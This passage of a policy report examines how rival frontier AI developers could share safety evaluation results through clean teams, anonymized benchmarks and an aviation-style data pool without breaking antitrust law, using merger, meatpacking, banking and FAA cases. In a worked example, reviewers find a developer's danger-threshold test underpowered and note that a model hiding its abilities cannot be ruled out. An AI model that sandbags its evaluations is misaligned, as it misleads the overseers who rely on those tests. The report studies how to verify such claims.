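The alleged violation lasted 94 days. The companies agreed in January 2025 to pay about $5.7 million, a record for gun jumping but only about 0.4% of the purchase price. They must also use a clean-team agreement in future deals with competitors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal*.

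The European Commission has imposed much larger fines, including on Altice, a telecoms group that already owned two smaller Portuguese operators. Altice signed an agreement to buy PT Portugal in December 2014, and the Commission cleared the deal the following April. According to the *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the Commission began asking questions after the Portuguese press reported on visits by Altice executives to PT Portugal before clearance. Altice had intervened in PT Portugal's commercial decisions and had received information about costs, profit margins and network expansion without a confidentiality agreement.

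In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for carrying it out before clearance. Altice argued that it had needed the information to value PT Portugal, but the EU's General Court replied that Altice had already signed the purchase agreement, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *EU Court Upholds Highest European Commission Gun-Jumping Fine* (2021). Two appeals reduced the total to about €115.2 million. Hengeler Mueller (2024) notes that the Court of Justice did not decide in its 2023 judgment whether an exchange of information could be gun jumping by itself, because the Commission had used the exchange only as further evidence of control.

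### Omnicare v. UnitedHealth

Courts have seldom examined an information barrier in a merger. Naughton counted ten US enforcement actions over premerger conduct in the 15 years before 2006, all of which settled. *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011) was the first federal appeals ruling on premerger information exchanges, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges*.

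In 2005 two health insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, were planning to merge while each negotiated drug prices with Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied nursing homes. Both insurers were also preparing plans for a new government drug program, and UnitedHealth could not value PacifiCare without knowing whether PacifiCare had priced its plans sensibly.

The appeals court's opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (Tinder, 2011) describes how two merging insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, shared information about their bids. An actuary from a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's staff, who gave him their projected average bids. He gave them UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope addressed to an executive who wasn't at the meeting. He then wrote a summary of the risks and withdrew from further work on the drug program. PacifiCare's outside lawyer removed what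 he considered competitively sensitive from the summary, and UnitedHealth's outside lawyer checked it again. Only a few UnitedHealth executives received it. They learned, for instance, that PacifiCare "appears to have appropriately priced the benefit differences", but not what the prices were.

PacifiCare still shared some sensitive information with UnitedHealth, telling it that PacifiCare expected to pay pharmacies 16% less than a standard wholesale price. UnitedHealth later agreed with Omnicare on a discount of only 12%. After the merger, UnitedHealth moved its business to PacifiCare's cheaper contract with Omnicare, and Omnicare sued, claiming that the insurers had coordinated their negotiations.

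The court ruled for the insurers because the evidence was at least as consistent with an ordinary merger as with a conspiracy. It gave weight to the general wording of the reports, the lawyers' editing and the short list of recipients. One email also suggests that the contract itself had stayed secret. In it, several weeks after the merger closed, the UnitedHealth vice president responsible for networks asked a PacifiCare employee whether PacifiCare had an agreement with Omnicare. But the court was deciding only whether Omnicare had enough evidence for a trial, so its ruling doesn't guarantee that other companies using the same safeguards will win.

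### Outside lawyers and inspection rooms in lawsuits

When one competitor sues another, each may need the other's confidential records to make its case. Courts often grant access under an "outside counsel only" order, which lets a party's law firm and approved experts read the records but bars the party itself from seeing them.

Companies also want their own lawyers to see the evidence. A trade court had refused to let a company's in-house lawyers see other companies' confidential information. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), the federal appeals court held that judges could not exclude lawyers merely because a company employed them. Judges had to consider whether each lawyer took part in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on or helping to make company decisions, such as pricing or product design, that are made in light of similar information about a competitor.

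This test would be useful to frontier AI developers because it depends on what people do rather than on their job titles. A public policy researcher at a competitor might pass. A safety researcher who helps decide when a model is ready for release would probably fail, as would an engineer whose test software is also used to train the next model.

In patent cases, courts can bar a lawyer who has read an opponent's technical secrets from helping to write patents in the same field. The model order of the federal court in Northern California, where many technology companies litigate, keeps this bar in place until two years after the case ends.

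AI developers have already used secured inspection in copyright suits. Under a 2024 protocol in a suit by authors against OpenAI, the authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. They had to leave their own devices outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data.

In a separate suit, OpenAI gave lawyers for the *New York Times* two virtual machines to search its training data. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the lawyers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not use it reliably. The lawyers did not claim that OpenAI had erased the data on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the lawyers had requested. Safety reviewers could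 avoid such a dispute by keeping their work on a machine that the developer cannot alter.

Unlike a clean team, a court can also order a company to produce missing files and punish it for destroying evidence.

### A clean team checks a danger threshold

Suppose developer A's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at a set of 20 difficult network break-ins. A says its new model is below the threshold. A has agreed to let developers B and C review such claims through a clean team.

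The team has five members: two former test engineers, one from B and one from C, who both left over a year ago; two specialists from a security firm; and a statistician. None of them works on training, products or release decisions at any developer, and they promise not to for a year after the review. One outside lawyer represents A, and another represents B and C.

The team works in a room at the office of A's lawyer. It examines the test plan, the log of every attempt, including abandoned ones, the scaffold, the computing budget for each attempt, and full transcripts that the team selects. A has to show that the tested model is the one it plans to release. The team does not need A's prices or launch plans, and it asks about training only where this affects the test, such as whether the model had practiced on the same break-ins.

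A has recorded 3 successes in 200 attempts, or 1.5%. The team notices that many attempts ran out of budget while the model was still making progress, so it asks A to repeat the test with ten times the budget. The model now succeeds 12 times in 200, or 6%. That is below the threshold, but the statistician says that with so few attempts the true rate could be slightly above 10%. After another 400 attempts, the total is 36 successes in 600. The rate is still 6%, but the plausible range has narrowed to about 4% to 8%, if each attempt is treated as independent. The team might have accepted the 1.5% figure if it had only been able to read A's records.

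Its finding could fit on one page:

> Developer A states that its new model is below the network-intrusion threshold in its safety framework. We read the complete test log and 60 transcripts of our choice, and A repeated the test under conditions we set. The evidence supports A's statement for the version we examined. A's original test gave the model too little computing power to support the statement, and A has since changed its method. We saw no sign that the model was hiding its abilities, but we cannot rule this out. This finding will no longer apply if A trains the model further or gives it new tools. All five members agree.

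Both lawyers check the page before it goes to the heads of safety at B and C. It leaves out the details most useful to a competitor, which are the success rate, the scaffold and the budget.

The timing of the page could still suggest to B and C that A will soon launch a new model. If A released only favorable findings, they could also take a missing page as a sign of an unfavorable one. The developers could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance that the team will report every quarter, whatever it finds.

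### Where the merger model fits badly

A merger's clean team disbands when the companies combine or the deal fails, but safety reviews would recur with each major model. The same few experts might examine developer A in March, B in June and C in September. By then they would know the test methods of all three and would find it hard to forget A's while advising C. Destroying the files after each review would protect A, but the next team couldn't check whether A had quietly made its test easier.

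Merging companies also have better ways to discover a lie than AI developers that review each other. A seller normally guarantees in the contract that certain information is accurate, and the buyer can inspect everything once it owns the company. Developers remain separate after a review, so one may never find out that the other's logs were incomplete. An antitrust agency may also go through companies' emails when it investigates a merger, but it doesn't routinely do so for developers.

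Finding suitable reviewers would be harder still. A merger team can exclude the sales department because a finance analyst can read a price list, but judging whether A's engineers got the most out of a model takes someone who has done similar work recently. At B or C, that person is likely to be improving the next model, and the FTC's guidance and the *U.S. Steel* test would exclude employees in that role.

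The lawyers' filter could also remove what makes a finding credible. A's lawyer might well strike the sentence about the original test because it embarrasses A and hints at how much computing power the model needs. B and C would then see only that five people had found the evidence sufficient. They would not know that the team had caught a mistake, which they might be making too. UnitedHealth could act on a vague summary because it only had to decide whether PacifiCare's plans made the purchase too risky, but B and C may have to decide whether A's test is good enough to copy.

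The developers could limit the filter by agreeing beforehand on what lawyers may remove, such as scores, computing budgets and dates. They could also give the team the right to say when a deletion has changed the meaning of its finding. These limits would make the finding more trustworthy, but A would have less control over its secrets and might show the team less.

Retired and former employees would solve part of the staffing problem because they have no current product to improve. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and somebody who left two years ago may not recognize a weak scaffold. Many also still own shares in their former employer, which gives them a financial interest in how its competitors do. People who leave one AI developer also often join another or start their own company.

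Consultants can keep their skills current by testing models from several developers. But they cost more, as Jones Day warns in the context of mergers. The few firms with the right skills may also depend on the same developers for most of their income, so a consultant who rejects developer A's evidence could lose A as a client.

Cooling-off periods would allow B and C to send active researchers. After a review, these researchers would spend, say, six months on work unrelated to training or product development. That is a long restriction for a two-week review. If B sent two people to each of four reviews a year, it would lose about four person-years of research annually, and ambitious researchers might refuse to go. B could enforce the restriction only on current employees, since California law would let the researchers resign and join another developer.

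## Anonymized benchmarking in meat processing and banking

Anonymized benchmarking avoids the staffing problem of clean teams because only an outside organization reads the raw records. Each company sends in its figures and gets back averages, rankings or individual entries with the names removed. Meat processors in the United States and large international banks have done this for decades, but only the meat processors' exchange led to a major antitrust case.

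### What Agri Stats collected and sold

Agri Stats, founded in Indiana in 1985, collects data from competing meat processors and sells them comparisons. The Justice Department sued it under Section 1 of the Sherman Act in September 2023, and six states joined. Prosecutors usually treat a data exchange as evidence of another agreement, such as price fixing. This suit challenged the exchange itself, which is rare according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), subscribers accounted for at least 90% of US chicken sales, about 90% of turkey sales and at least 80% of pork sales.

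Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems rather than through a survey. A specialist first visited each new subscriber to match its accounts to Agri Stats' categories. For chicken, the data covered feed costs, bird weights, wages and production line speeds, as well as the customer, price and quantity for every sale. Agri Stats audited the data it received. Under its "give-to-get" policy, a processor had to submit complete data for all its plants to receive the reports.

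These checks made it much harder to hide bad figures than in a review that relies on files the company chooses to show. But the government counted the checks against Agri Stats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the case and its settlement, treats reliability as one of the features that make an exchange more dangerous, because rivals can coordinate more easily when they trust each other's figures. Frontier AI developers would also need reliable data for a safety review, so they would have to reduce the antitrust risk in other ways, such as leaving out prices and launch plans.

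The weekly sales reports contained data 6 to 13 days old, and the monthly reports data 30 to 60 days old. Agri Stats divided products by cut, weight, packaging and method of preservation, sometimes so finely that only two processors sold the same item. For each item, a processor saw its own price, the average price, the average of the highest quarter of prices, and its rank. It also saw how much more it could have earned by charging those higher prices. Other reports gave costs and output for individual plants, including the number of young breeding hens, which processors could use to forecast the supply of chicken months ahead.

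A processor that ranked seventh out of eight on price could raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because nearly every competitor already charged more. Supermarkets and restaurants couldn't use the reports to see when they were overpaying, because Agri Stats refused to sell to them. According to the complaint, Tyson told its sales staff in 2010 to have "price courage" and tracked how far its prices were below the national average. Over the next two years or so, it raised the average price of chicken packed for supermarkets by more than 20%. Sales executives at Tyson and Smithfield testified that they knew of no case where their companies had used the reports to lower a price.

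The government's economist, Marc Rysman, tried to estimate the reports' overall effect by comparing pork and turkey prices before and after 2019, when Agri Stats stopped its reports on those meats in response to private lawsuits. Allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. He also found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed was low as to cut one that the reports showed was high.

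No trial tested these estimates. The lawsuits that ended the pork and turkey reports may also have made processors more cautious about raising prices, and the pandemic disrupted meat plants soon afterward. This weakens the before-and-after figures as evidence but doesn't affect the chicken comparison.

### How processors identified one another

Agri Stats removed names from the figures but listed the participating companies and plants at the front of its reports, so a reader only had to match the list to the rows. An unusual product could identify a plant in one report, and the reader could then find that plant in other reports by matching its figures, which Agri Stats often gave to four decimal places. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that he did this. Tyson also held regular meetings to analyze pork data after what staff called the "naming process". A Butterball employee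 boasted of identifying the companies in a turkey ranking "with 100% certainty".

Some companies may have learned their rivals' figures more directly, by swapping reports. Chicken buyers accused about 20 producers of conspiring to raise prices in a separate lawsuit, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, and a 2023 opinion in that case from the Northern District of Illinois mentions evidence that some of the producers swapped reports. Each producer's copy showed its own supply data and hid everyone else's, so two producers that swapped copies would have seen each other's data immediately.

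Agri Stats' staff also allegedly gave away information. In 2016, a Cargill employee asked her account manager about complaints that Cargill's ground turkey was too expensive. The manager replied with the difference between Cargill's price and other suppliers' prices at three named grocery chains. Better statistical methods would not have prevented this disclosure. The complaint also alleges that Agri Stats knew subscribers were identifying each other and did nothing to stop it.

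An AI benchmark could leak information in similar ways. Suppose an anonymous table shows that one developer used 1,187 questions to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, and the developer has given the same number in a public report on the model. Its rivals could then tell that everything else in that row describes the same developer. Replacing the number with "more than 1,000" would remove this clue without much loss to readers who want to know whether they are testing enough.

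### The defense and the settlement

In its answer to the complaint, Agri Stats denied the allegations and described its service as benchmarking. It later asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and that Agri Stats's reports didn't disclose actual prices or production volumes. It also compared the reports to ordinary benchmarking studies that help companies cut costs. Judge John Tunheim refused the request in February 2026 because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex (2026).

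The parties settled on May 7, shortly before what would have been the first federal trial in decades to focus on an information exchange. Agri Stats must stop its sales reports. It can still report costs and output, but mostly as averages for the industry or for each quarter of it, without ranking the processors or revealing who took part. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days must have passed since any production decision they reflect. Meat buyers can now purchase most of the reports, and a monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for up to seven years.

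Agri Stats' president told the AP, in *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case* (2026), that the company had been "instrumental" in making the chicken industry more efficient. Benchmarking may well have helped, because a plant manager who learns that other plants use less feed has a reason to find out why. The government accepted that exchanges can spread efficient practices, but said that companies have less reason to innovate if rivals can copy them quickly. AI developers could also have less reason to innovate if a benchmark reveals a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

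Some antitrust lawyers thought the settlement far too weak. Basel Musharbash said in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* that it "legalizes meat price-fixing" and merely lets large retailers and distributors join in. His objection has some merit, because a supermarket that learns it is overpaying may negotiate a better price without passing the savings on to shoppers. But the ban on sales reports removes the figures that processors used most directly to raise prices.

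The court gave final approval to the Justice Department's settlement with Agri Stats in September 2026, according to Clough (2026), in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its reports were illegal. Agri Stats has also settled private lawsuits over chicken, turkey and pork, according to DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026). In November, a judge approved about $90 million in turkey buyers' settlements with six producers and Agri Stats, according to Wood (2026), in *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*.

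### ORX, the banks' loss exchange

Banks use the term "operational losses" for money lost through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and mistakes. The worst losses are so rare that a bank can't estimate their likelihood from its own history. In 2002, twelve banks founded ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, to pool their loss records. Regulators were then preparing rules that would let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses, but only if it also took account of losses at other banks. Regulators have since replaced these models with a standard formula, but banks still use the pooled records to work out what could go wrong and how much it might cost.

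A member bank normally reports every loss of €20,000 or more to ORX. Suppose a trader conceals bad trades that cost the bank €3 million. The entry gives the amount, any money the bank recovered, the country, the part of the business, and a category such as internal fraud. It also gives the dates when the fraud happened, when the bank discovered it, and when the bank recorded the loss in its accounts. Banks also report their income so ORX can compare losses at banks of different sizes.

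ORX removes the bank's name from each entry and sends the pooled entries back to the members, with summaries that let each bank compare itself with the rest. Wider categories, such as a world region instead of a country, make it harder to guess which bank submitted an entry. Only banks that contribute get the detailed data, though ORX publishes some overall figures.

ORX is a nonprofit that belongs to its members, who elect its board. Groups of the members' risk specialists agree on common definitions so that losses are comparable. Otherwise, if one bank recorded a scandal as a single loss of €50 million and another recorded a similar one as a thousand losses of €50,000, they would appear to have very different problems. ORX checks entries for errors and gaps, but unlike Agri Stats, which took data straight from processors' ledgers, it doesn't take entries straight from a bank's ledgers.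 It can rely to some extent on bank supervisors, who expect banks to keep loss records and have them independently reviewed.

ORX gives its members records of individual losses, whereas Agri Stats' sales reports mostly gave averages. Yet no competition authority appears to have challenged ORX. A bank can't tell from a rival's old fraud loss what that rival will charge for a mortgage next month. ORX also has around 100 members, so an entry without a name could have come from almost any of them. The largest losses are an exception. A bank that saw a €4.9 billion loss from unauthorized trading in January 2008 would know that it belonged to Société Générale, but newspapers reported that loss the same month.

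A similar record of AI incidents and near misses would be useful to developers, because each of them also sees only a few serious ones. But if three developers contributed, each would know that any incident that wasn't its own came from one of the other two, and the description would often reveal which.

### The 1996 conditions and their withdrawal

For nearly three decades, US companies had a numerical rule for designing a benchmark. In 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC published policy statements on health care, which covered surveys of prices and wages among hospitals and other providers. The agencies said they would not challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

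- A third party, such as a consultant, university or trade association, managed the survey.
- The data from participants were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- The results were aggregated enough that recipients could not identify any provider's prices or wages.

Lawyers in other industries used the same numbers. A survey that failed a condition wasn't automatically illegal, but it lost this protection and the agencies could examine it case by case.

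Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, argued that year that software could now extract competitive value from data more than three months old. In court filings since then, the department has also argued that aggregating data doesn't by itself make an exchange safe. It told one court to consider whether the exchange would tend to suppress competition, even if the data were anonymous or old, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

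Nothing equally specific has replaced the conditions. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and FTC (2026) acknowledged that this had "left the industry without guidance" when they asked for comments on a new version in February 2026. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia replied that they wanted case-by-case analysis and no exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation between AI companies needed clearer guidance.

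The European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023, the year the US agencies withdrew the health-care statements. The Commission considers whether recipients could work out an individual company's figures with reasonable certainty, rather than setting a minimum number of contributors or a maximum share. It also sets no fixed age limit for the data, because data lose their value faster in some markets than in others. A three-month-old price may be useless where prices change daily but still current where companies sign annual contracts.

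The Commission also warns that averages can help a very small group of companies coordinate. If a handful of sellers have an understanding to keep prices high, they can tell from a drop in the average that one of them has broken it. In a case about British tractor sales that reached the Court of Justice in 1998, the Commission had objected to local sales totals based on fewer than ten tractors, because a seller could subtract its own sales and infer a rival's. A company can't escape liability just by sending its data through a consultant or a trade association.

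### Averages of two, three and six companies

An average reveals more about each company when fewer companies contribute. If *n* companies have an average of *A*, a company whose own figure is *x* can calculate the others' total as *nA − x*. With two companies, this is the rival's exact figure. If the average is 12 and yours is 10, your rival's is 2 × 12 − 10 = 14.

If three companies average 14 and your own figure is 10, the other two figures total 3 × 14 − 10 = 32. You can't tell whether they are 16 and 16 or 12 and 20. But if one of those companies has hinted publicly that its figure is between 18 and 20, the other's must be between 12 and 14. If two of the three companies share their figures with each other, they can calculate the third's exactly.

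A series of reports can reveal a company's figure even in a larger group. If five companies average 20 and the average rises to 22 when a sixth joins, the newcomer's figure is 6 × 22 − 5 × 20 = 32, provided the first five figures haven't changed. An aggregator can prevent this by waiting until several companies have joined before it updates the average.

The limit on shares makes it harder to work out a large company's figure from a weighted average. Larger companies count for more in such an average, so it can be close to the largest company's own figure. Suppose one company has 70% of the weight and the average is 17. A rival that knows the smaller companies are all at about 10 can work out that the large one is at about (17 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.7 = 20.

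Three frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would fail both of the 1996 tests. They are two short of the minimum of five, and at least one of them would exceed the 25% limit however the aggregator weighted them, because the largest of three shares that add up to 100% is at least 33.3%.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry nonprofit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all six contribute equally to a benchmark, each accounts for 16.7% and the benchmark passes. It still passes with five contributors at 20% each, but fails with four. Many statistics would have fewer than six contributors, since some members may not have run a particular test or trained a model powerful enough to need it. A benchmark with all six could also fail if the aggregator weighted members by number of users or computing power, because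 the largest might then exceed 25%.

Investment ties between members make the group effectively smaller. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If an investor learned its partner's figure this way, it could subtract that figure as well as its own from the total.

The Agri Stats settlement has looser numerical limits. A statistic that covers at least half of an industry segment's sales needs data from only three processors, none of which accounts for more than 70%. Agri Stats' subsidiary EMI may continue its less detailed price reports, which anyone can buy, but any new product category must include data from five processors, none of which accounts for more than 50%.

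| Rule | Minimum contributors | Maximum share | Three equal contributors | Six equal contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care statements, 1996 (withdrawn) | 5 | 25% | Fail both tests | Pass |
| Agri Stats' remaining reports, 2026 | 3 | 70% | Pass | Pass |
| New EMI price categories, 2026 | 5 | 50% | Fail on number | Pass |
| EU guidelines, 2023 | None set | None set | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

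Passing the second test should give three developers little comfort. The settlement binds only one company, and it also requires minimum ages for the data, sales to outsiders and a monitor, and bans sales reports. WilmerHale notes that it does not offer general guidance of the kind the agencies withdrew. The 1996 numbers no longer protect anyone either, but they are still a sensible minimum for a benchmark designer who wants to keep contributors anonymous.

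### Safety figures as ranges or yes/no answers

With so few contributors, developers would have to give up precision, but some safety figures would be almost as useful without it. A developer that takes three weeks to review a serious alert from its monitoring system would learn something important from knowing that every other developer takes less than two days, even without their exact times. Approximate figures would also be enough for the time a developer takes to fix a reported weakness in its safeguards, or the share of its internal AI use that it monitors. For that share, bands such as "under 50%", "50% to 90%" and "over 90%" would show a developer that it was far behind.

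Developers could also benchmark their computing budgets for tests this way. Developer A, which gave its model too little computing power in the earlier clean-team example, might have noticed the mistake on its own if a benchmark had shown that most developers used at least five times as much per attempt. The aggregator could report such a ratio without revealing any developer's budget.

Yes/no questions suit matters of procedure. Developers could say whether they test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, whether outside testers finish before staff start using a model widely, and whether anyone outside the product team can stop a release. But "Is your model below its danger threshold?" would be a poor question, because Developer A could truthfully have answered yes both before and after it corrected its test, even though the corrected success rate was four times as high.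 Developers also set different thresholds and use different tests, so six "yes" answers might not mean the same thing. They would need common definitions first, as the banks did.

Even totals of yes/no answers can reveal how individual companies answered. If all six developers answer no, each learns every other developer's answer. If only one answers no, it learns that the others all answered yes, and each of them knows the "no" came from one of five rivals. With three developers, each of the other two could narrow the source of a single "no" to two rivals. An aggregator could report only whether a majority answered yes, which would hide a lone "no" but also how unusual it was.

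Adding random errors works well in large surveys but poorly with only six developers. Suppose each developer secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise answers yes or no according to a second flip. Nobody can be sure that a particular "no" is genuine. But if three of the six would truthfully answer yes, the expected number of yeses is 3, and if five would, it is only 4. Chance typically moves the result by about 1, so a single survey could hardly distinguish the two cases. Cryptography, which a later section covers, could hide the individual answers from the aggregator, but it can't stop a recipient from subtracting its own answer from the published result.

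A benchmark could also encourage the wrong changes. Tyson raised its prices to meet the average. A developer that uses 20% of its computing power for monitoring might cut back if it learned that its rivals use 5%. Such a figure would also reveal costs, which is another reason to leave it out. Questions about how quickly developers review alerts carry less of this risk, but a developer that learns it is the fastest may still decide to slow down.

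## Airline flight data pooled at a neutral research organization

Since 2007, a growing number of competing US airlines have sent their flight records to the same outside organization. One airline may have a certain kind of near miss only two or three times a year, too few to tell a hazard from bad luck. If a dozen other airlines have had it too, the cause may be an airport's layout or a piece of equipment they all use.

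The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) looks for safety patterns in flight data pooled from airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set it up with the industry, but the data go to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. The FAA (2020) told Congress that companies were unwilling to share sensitive data until rules existed for protecting it and removing names. MITRE was acceptable as the holder of the data because it doesn't fly passengers, sell aircraft or punish pilots.

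### From a cockpit warning to a safety measure

Suppose an airliner is descending over hills toward an airport in Northern California. A warning system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the ground and issues a "pull up" warning, although the aircraft is at a safe altitude. An onboard recorder stores the warning along with the altitude, speed and hundreds of other measurements. After the flight, the airline downloads the data, and its software flags any measurement that crossed a preset limit. The captain can also file a written report, which might explain that a controller had told the crew to descend early.

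The airline then shares both records with ASIAS under an agreement with MITRE that covers their storage, use and release. Airlines removed crew and company names before submitting anything, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. In the program's early years, the data sat on separate private servers, and analysts ran queries across all of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

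Removing names made it harder to connect a captain's report with the recorder data from the same flight. In 2015 the participants agreed to let ASIAS match records flight by flight. According to the FAA, the intake process removes the aircraft's tail number and encrypts other flight details before analysts combine the recorder data with crew reports, radar tracks and weather. Airlines can look up their own figures, so MITRE must still keep some link between the data and each airline.

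The audit found that an Executive Board had to approve every analysis MITRE did. The board's members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations. One of the program's first studies looked into reports that false or overly cautious terrain warnings were increasing in Northern California. Such warnings are hazardous because a crew that has heard many false ones may hesitate at a real one. The analysts later used their findings to identify other places in the country with frequent warnings.

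An airline can also compare itself with the rest of the industry through a password-protected website. It might find that its crews get six terrain warnings per 10,000 approaches, while similar airlines average two. It would then have a reason to check its procedures, but it couldn't see which airlines had the lowest rates.

The board passes its findings to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry that decides whether anyone should act on them. CAST adopted three measures on terrain warnings after the study. CAST's measures are voluntary for airlines, and ASIAS tracks the data afterward to see whether they work.

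The Executive Board has since become the US Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from industry and one from government, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025).

### What the regulator may see

The FAA helps run ASIAS, but most FAA inspectors can't use its confidential data. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access, mainly for people who worked on ASIAS or CAST. Inspectors could see an airline's confidential data only if the airline chose to show them, or if they joined an approved study under strict nondisclosure rules.

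An inspector whose airline is about to introduce a new type of aircraft would benefit from knowing what had gone wrong with it at other airlines. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) surveyed inspectors and the analysts who support them, and 74% of those who knew about ASIAS thought that national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised in 2009 to provide such trends by the end of 2010, but the auditors found that inspectors still didn't have them.

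The FAA's caution is understandable, because airlines have stopped cooperating before. American and Delta once withdrew from the crew-reporting program over concerns that pilots would be punished, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. But the auditors asked only for combined figures without names, which an inspector could hardly use against a particular pilot, so the FAA could probably have provided them without losing the airlines' trust.

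### Rules against punishment and publication

One of ASIAS's founding principles is that nobody may use its data to punish. A 2001 federal regulation bars the FAA from penalizing an airline or its employees based on recorder data the airline collects under an FAA-approved program, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Crew reports get similar protection if a committee representing the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union accepts them.

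Airlines also worry that their data could become public, because journalists and competitors can request FAA records under US freedom-of-information law. Congress created an exception for safety information that companies submit voluntarily, and the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put it into practice. The FAA must issue an order for each program that explains why the information needs protection.

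A newer order, which the FAA proposed in August 2025 and has since finalized, covers the US Aviation Safety Team. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the order protects safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, potentially forever. It doesn't protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA can still publish combined or de-identified information, for example to explain why it is changing a rule.

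These rules limit the FAA, but a court can still order an airline to hand over its own copies. In *In re Air Crash at Lexington* (2008), a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat Comair's crew reports as privileged in a lawsuit over a crash that killed 49 people.

### How complete the data are

Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. By September 2020, the program had data from 41 airlines that accounted for 99% of US airline operations. That same year, the FAA reported more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports. More than 220 operators now take part, including business jet and helicopter companies, according to ASIAS.

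In 2013, ASIAS members accounted for 95% of airline operations, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41%. Some older aircraft couldn't record the data, and one airline captured just 60% to 75% of what its aircraft generated because it lacked staff to download the rest. MITRE could ask airlines to improve their data collection but couldn't require it.

Airlines sorted crew reports into inconsistent categories, so MITRE translated the reports into a common set of terms and used software to reclassify them. It also treated the reports only as signs of possible risk, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them.

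### The fall in US fatality risk

The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This drop can't be credited to ASIAS, which began in the fall of 2007. According to ASIAS's own history, CAST announced an 83% improvement that fall. CAST didn't adopt its first measures based on ASIAS data until 2009.

Some airlines had started their own recorder and reporting programs before ASIAS existed, and the data they collected may have contributed. But airlines also installed better warning equipment, replaced old aircraft and improved training during those years. CAST also based its early work on investigations of past accidents. These effects would be very hard to separate.

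There is better evidence that ASIAS has led to particular safety measures. Of the 76 measures that CAST identified between 2007 and 2013, five came from confidential ASIAS data. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident. In 2022, after about a decade of work, ASIAS's analysis led the FAA to angle the approach to one runway at Denver by three degrees, so that aircraft landing on neighboring runways would set off fewer collision warnings. Nobody can say how many crashes these measures prevented, because fatal airline accidents had become so rare.

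### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that data showing repeated close encounters had been available, but that the FAA hadn't analyzed them sufficiently or acted in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*).

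Early estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones, and there was no standard definition of a close encounter, according to Price (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. One FAA system counted 390 encounters a month between airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another counted about 66 a month within 1,000 feet and fewer than six within 500 feet.

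The FAA also mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad. So even with standard instruments and a long practice of sharing data, people in aviation missed a pattern that was in the records.

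### OpenAI's airline parallel

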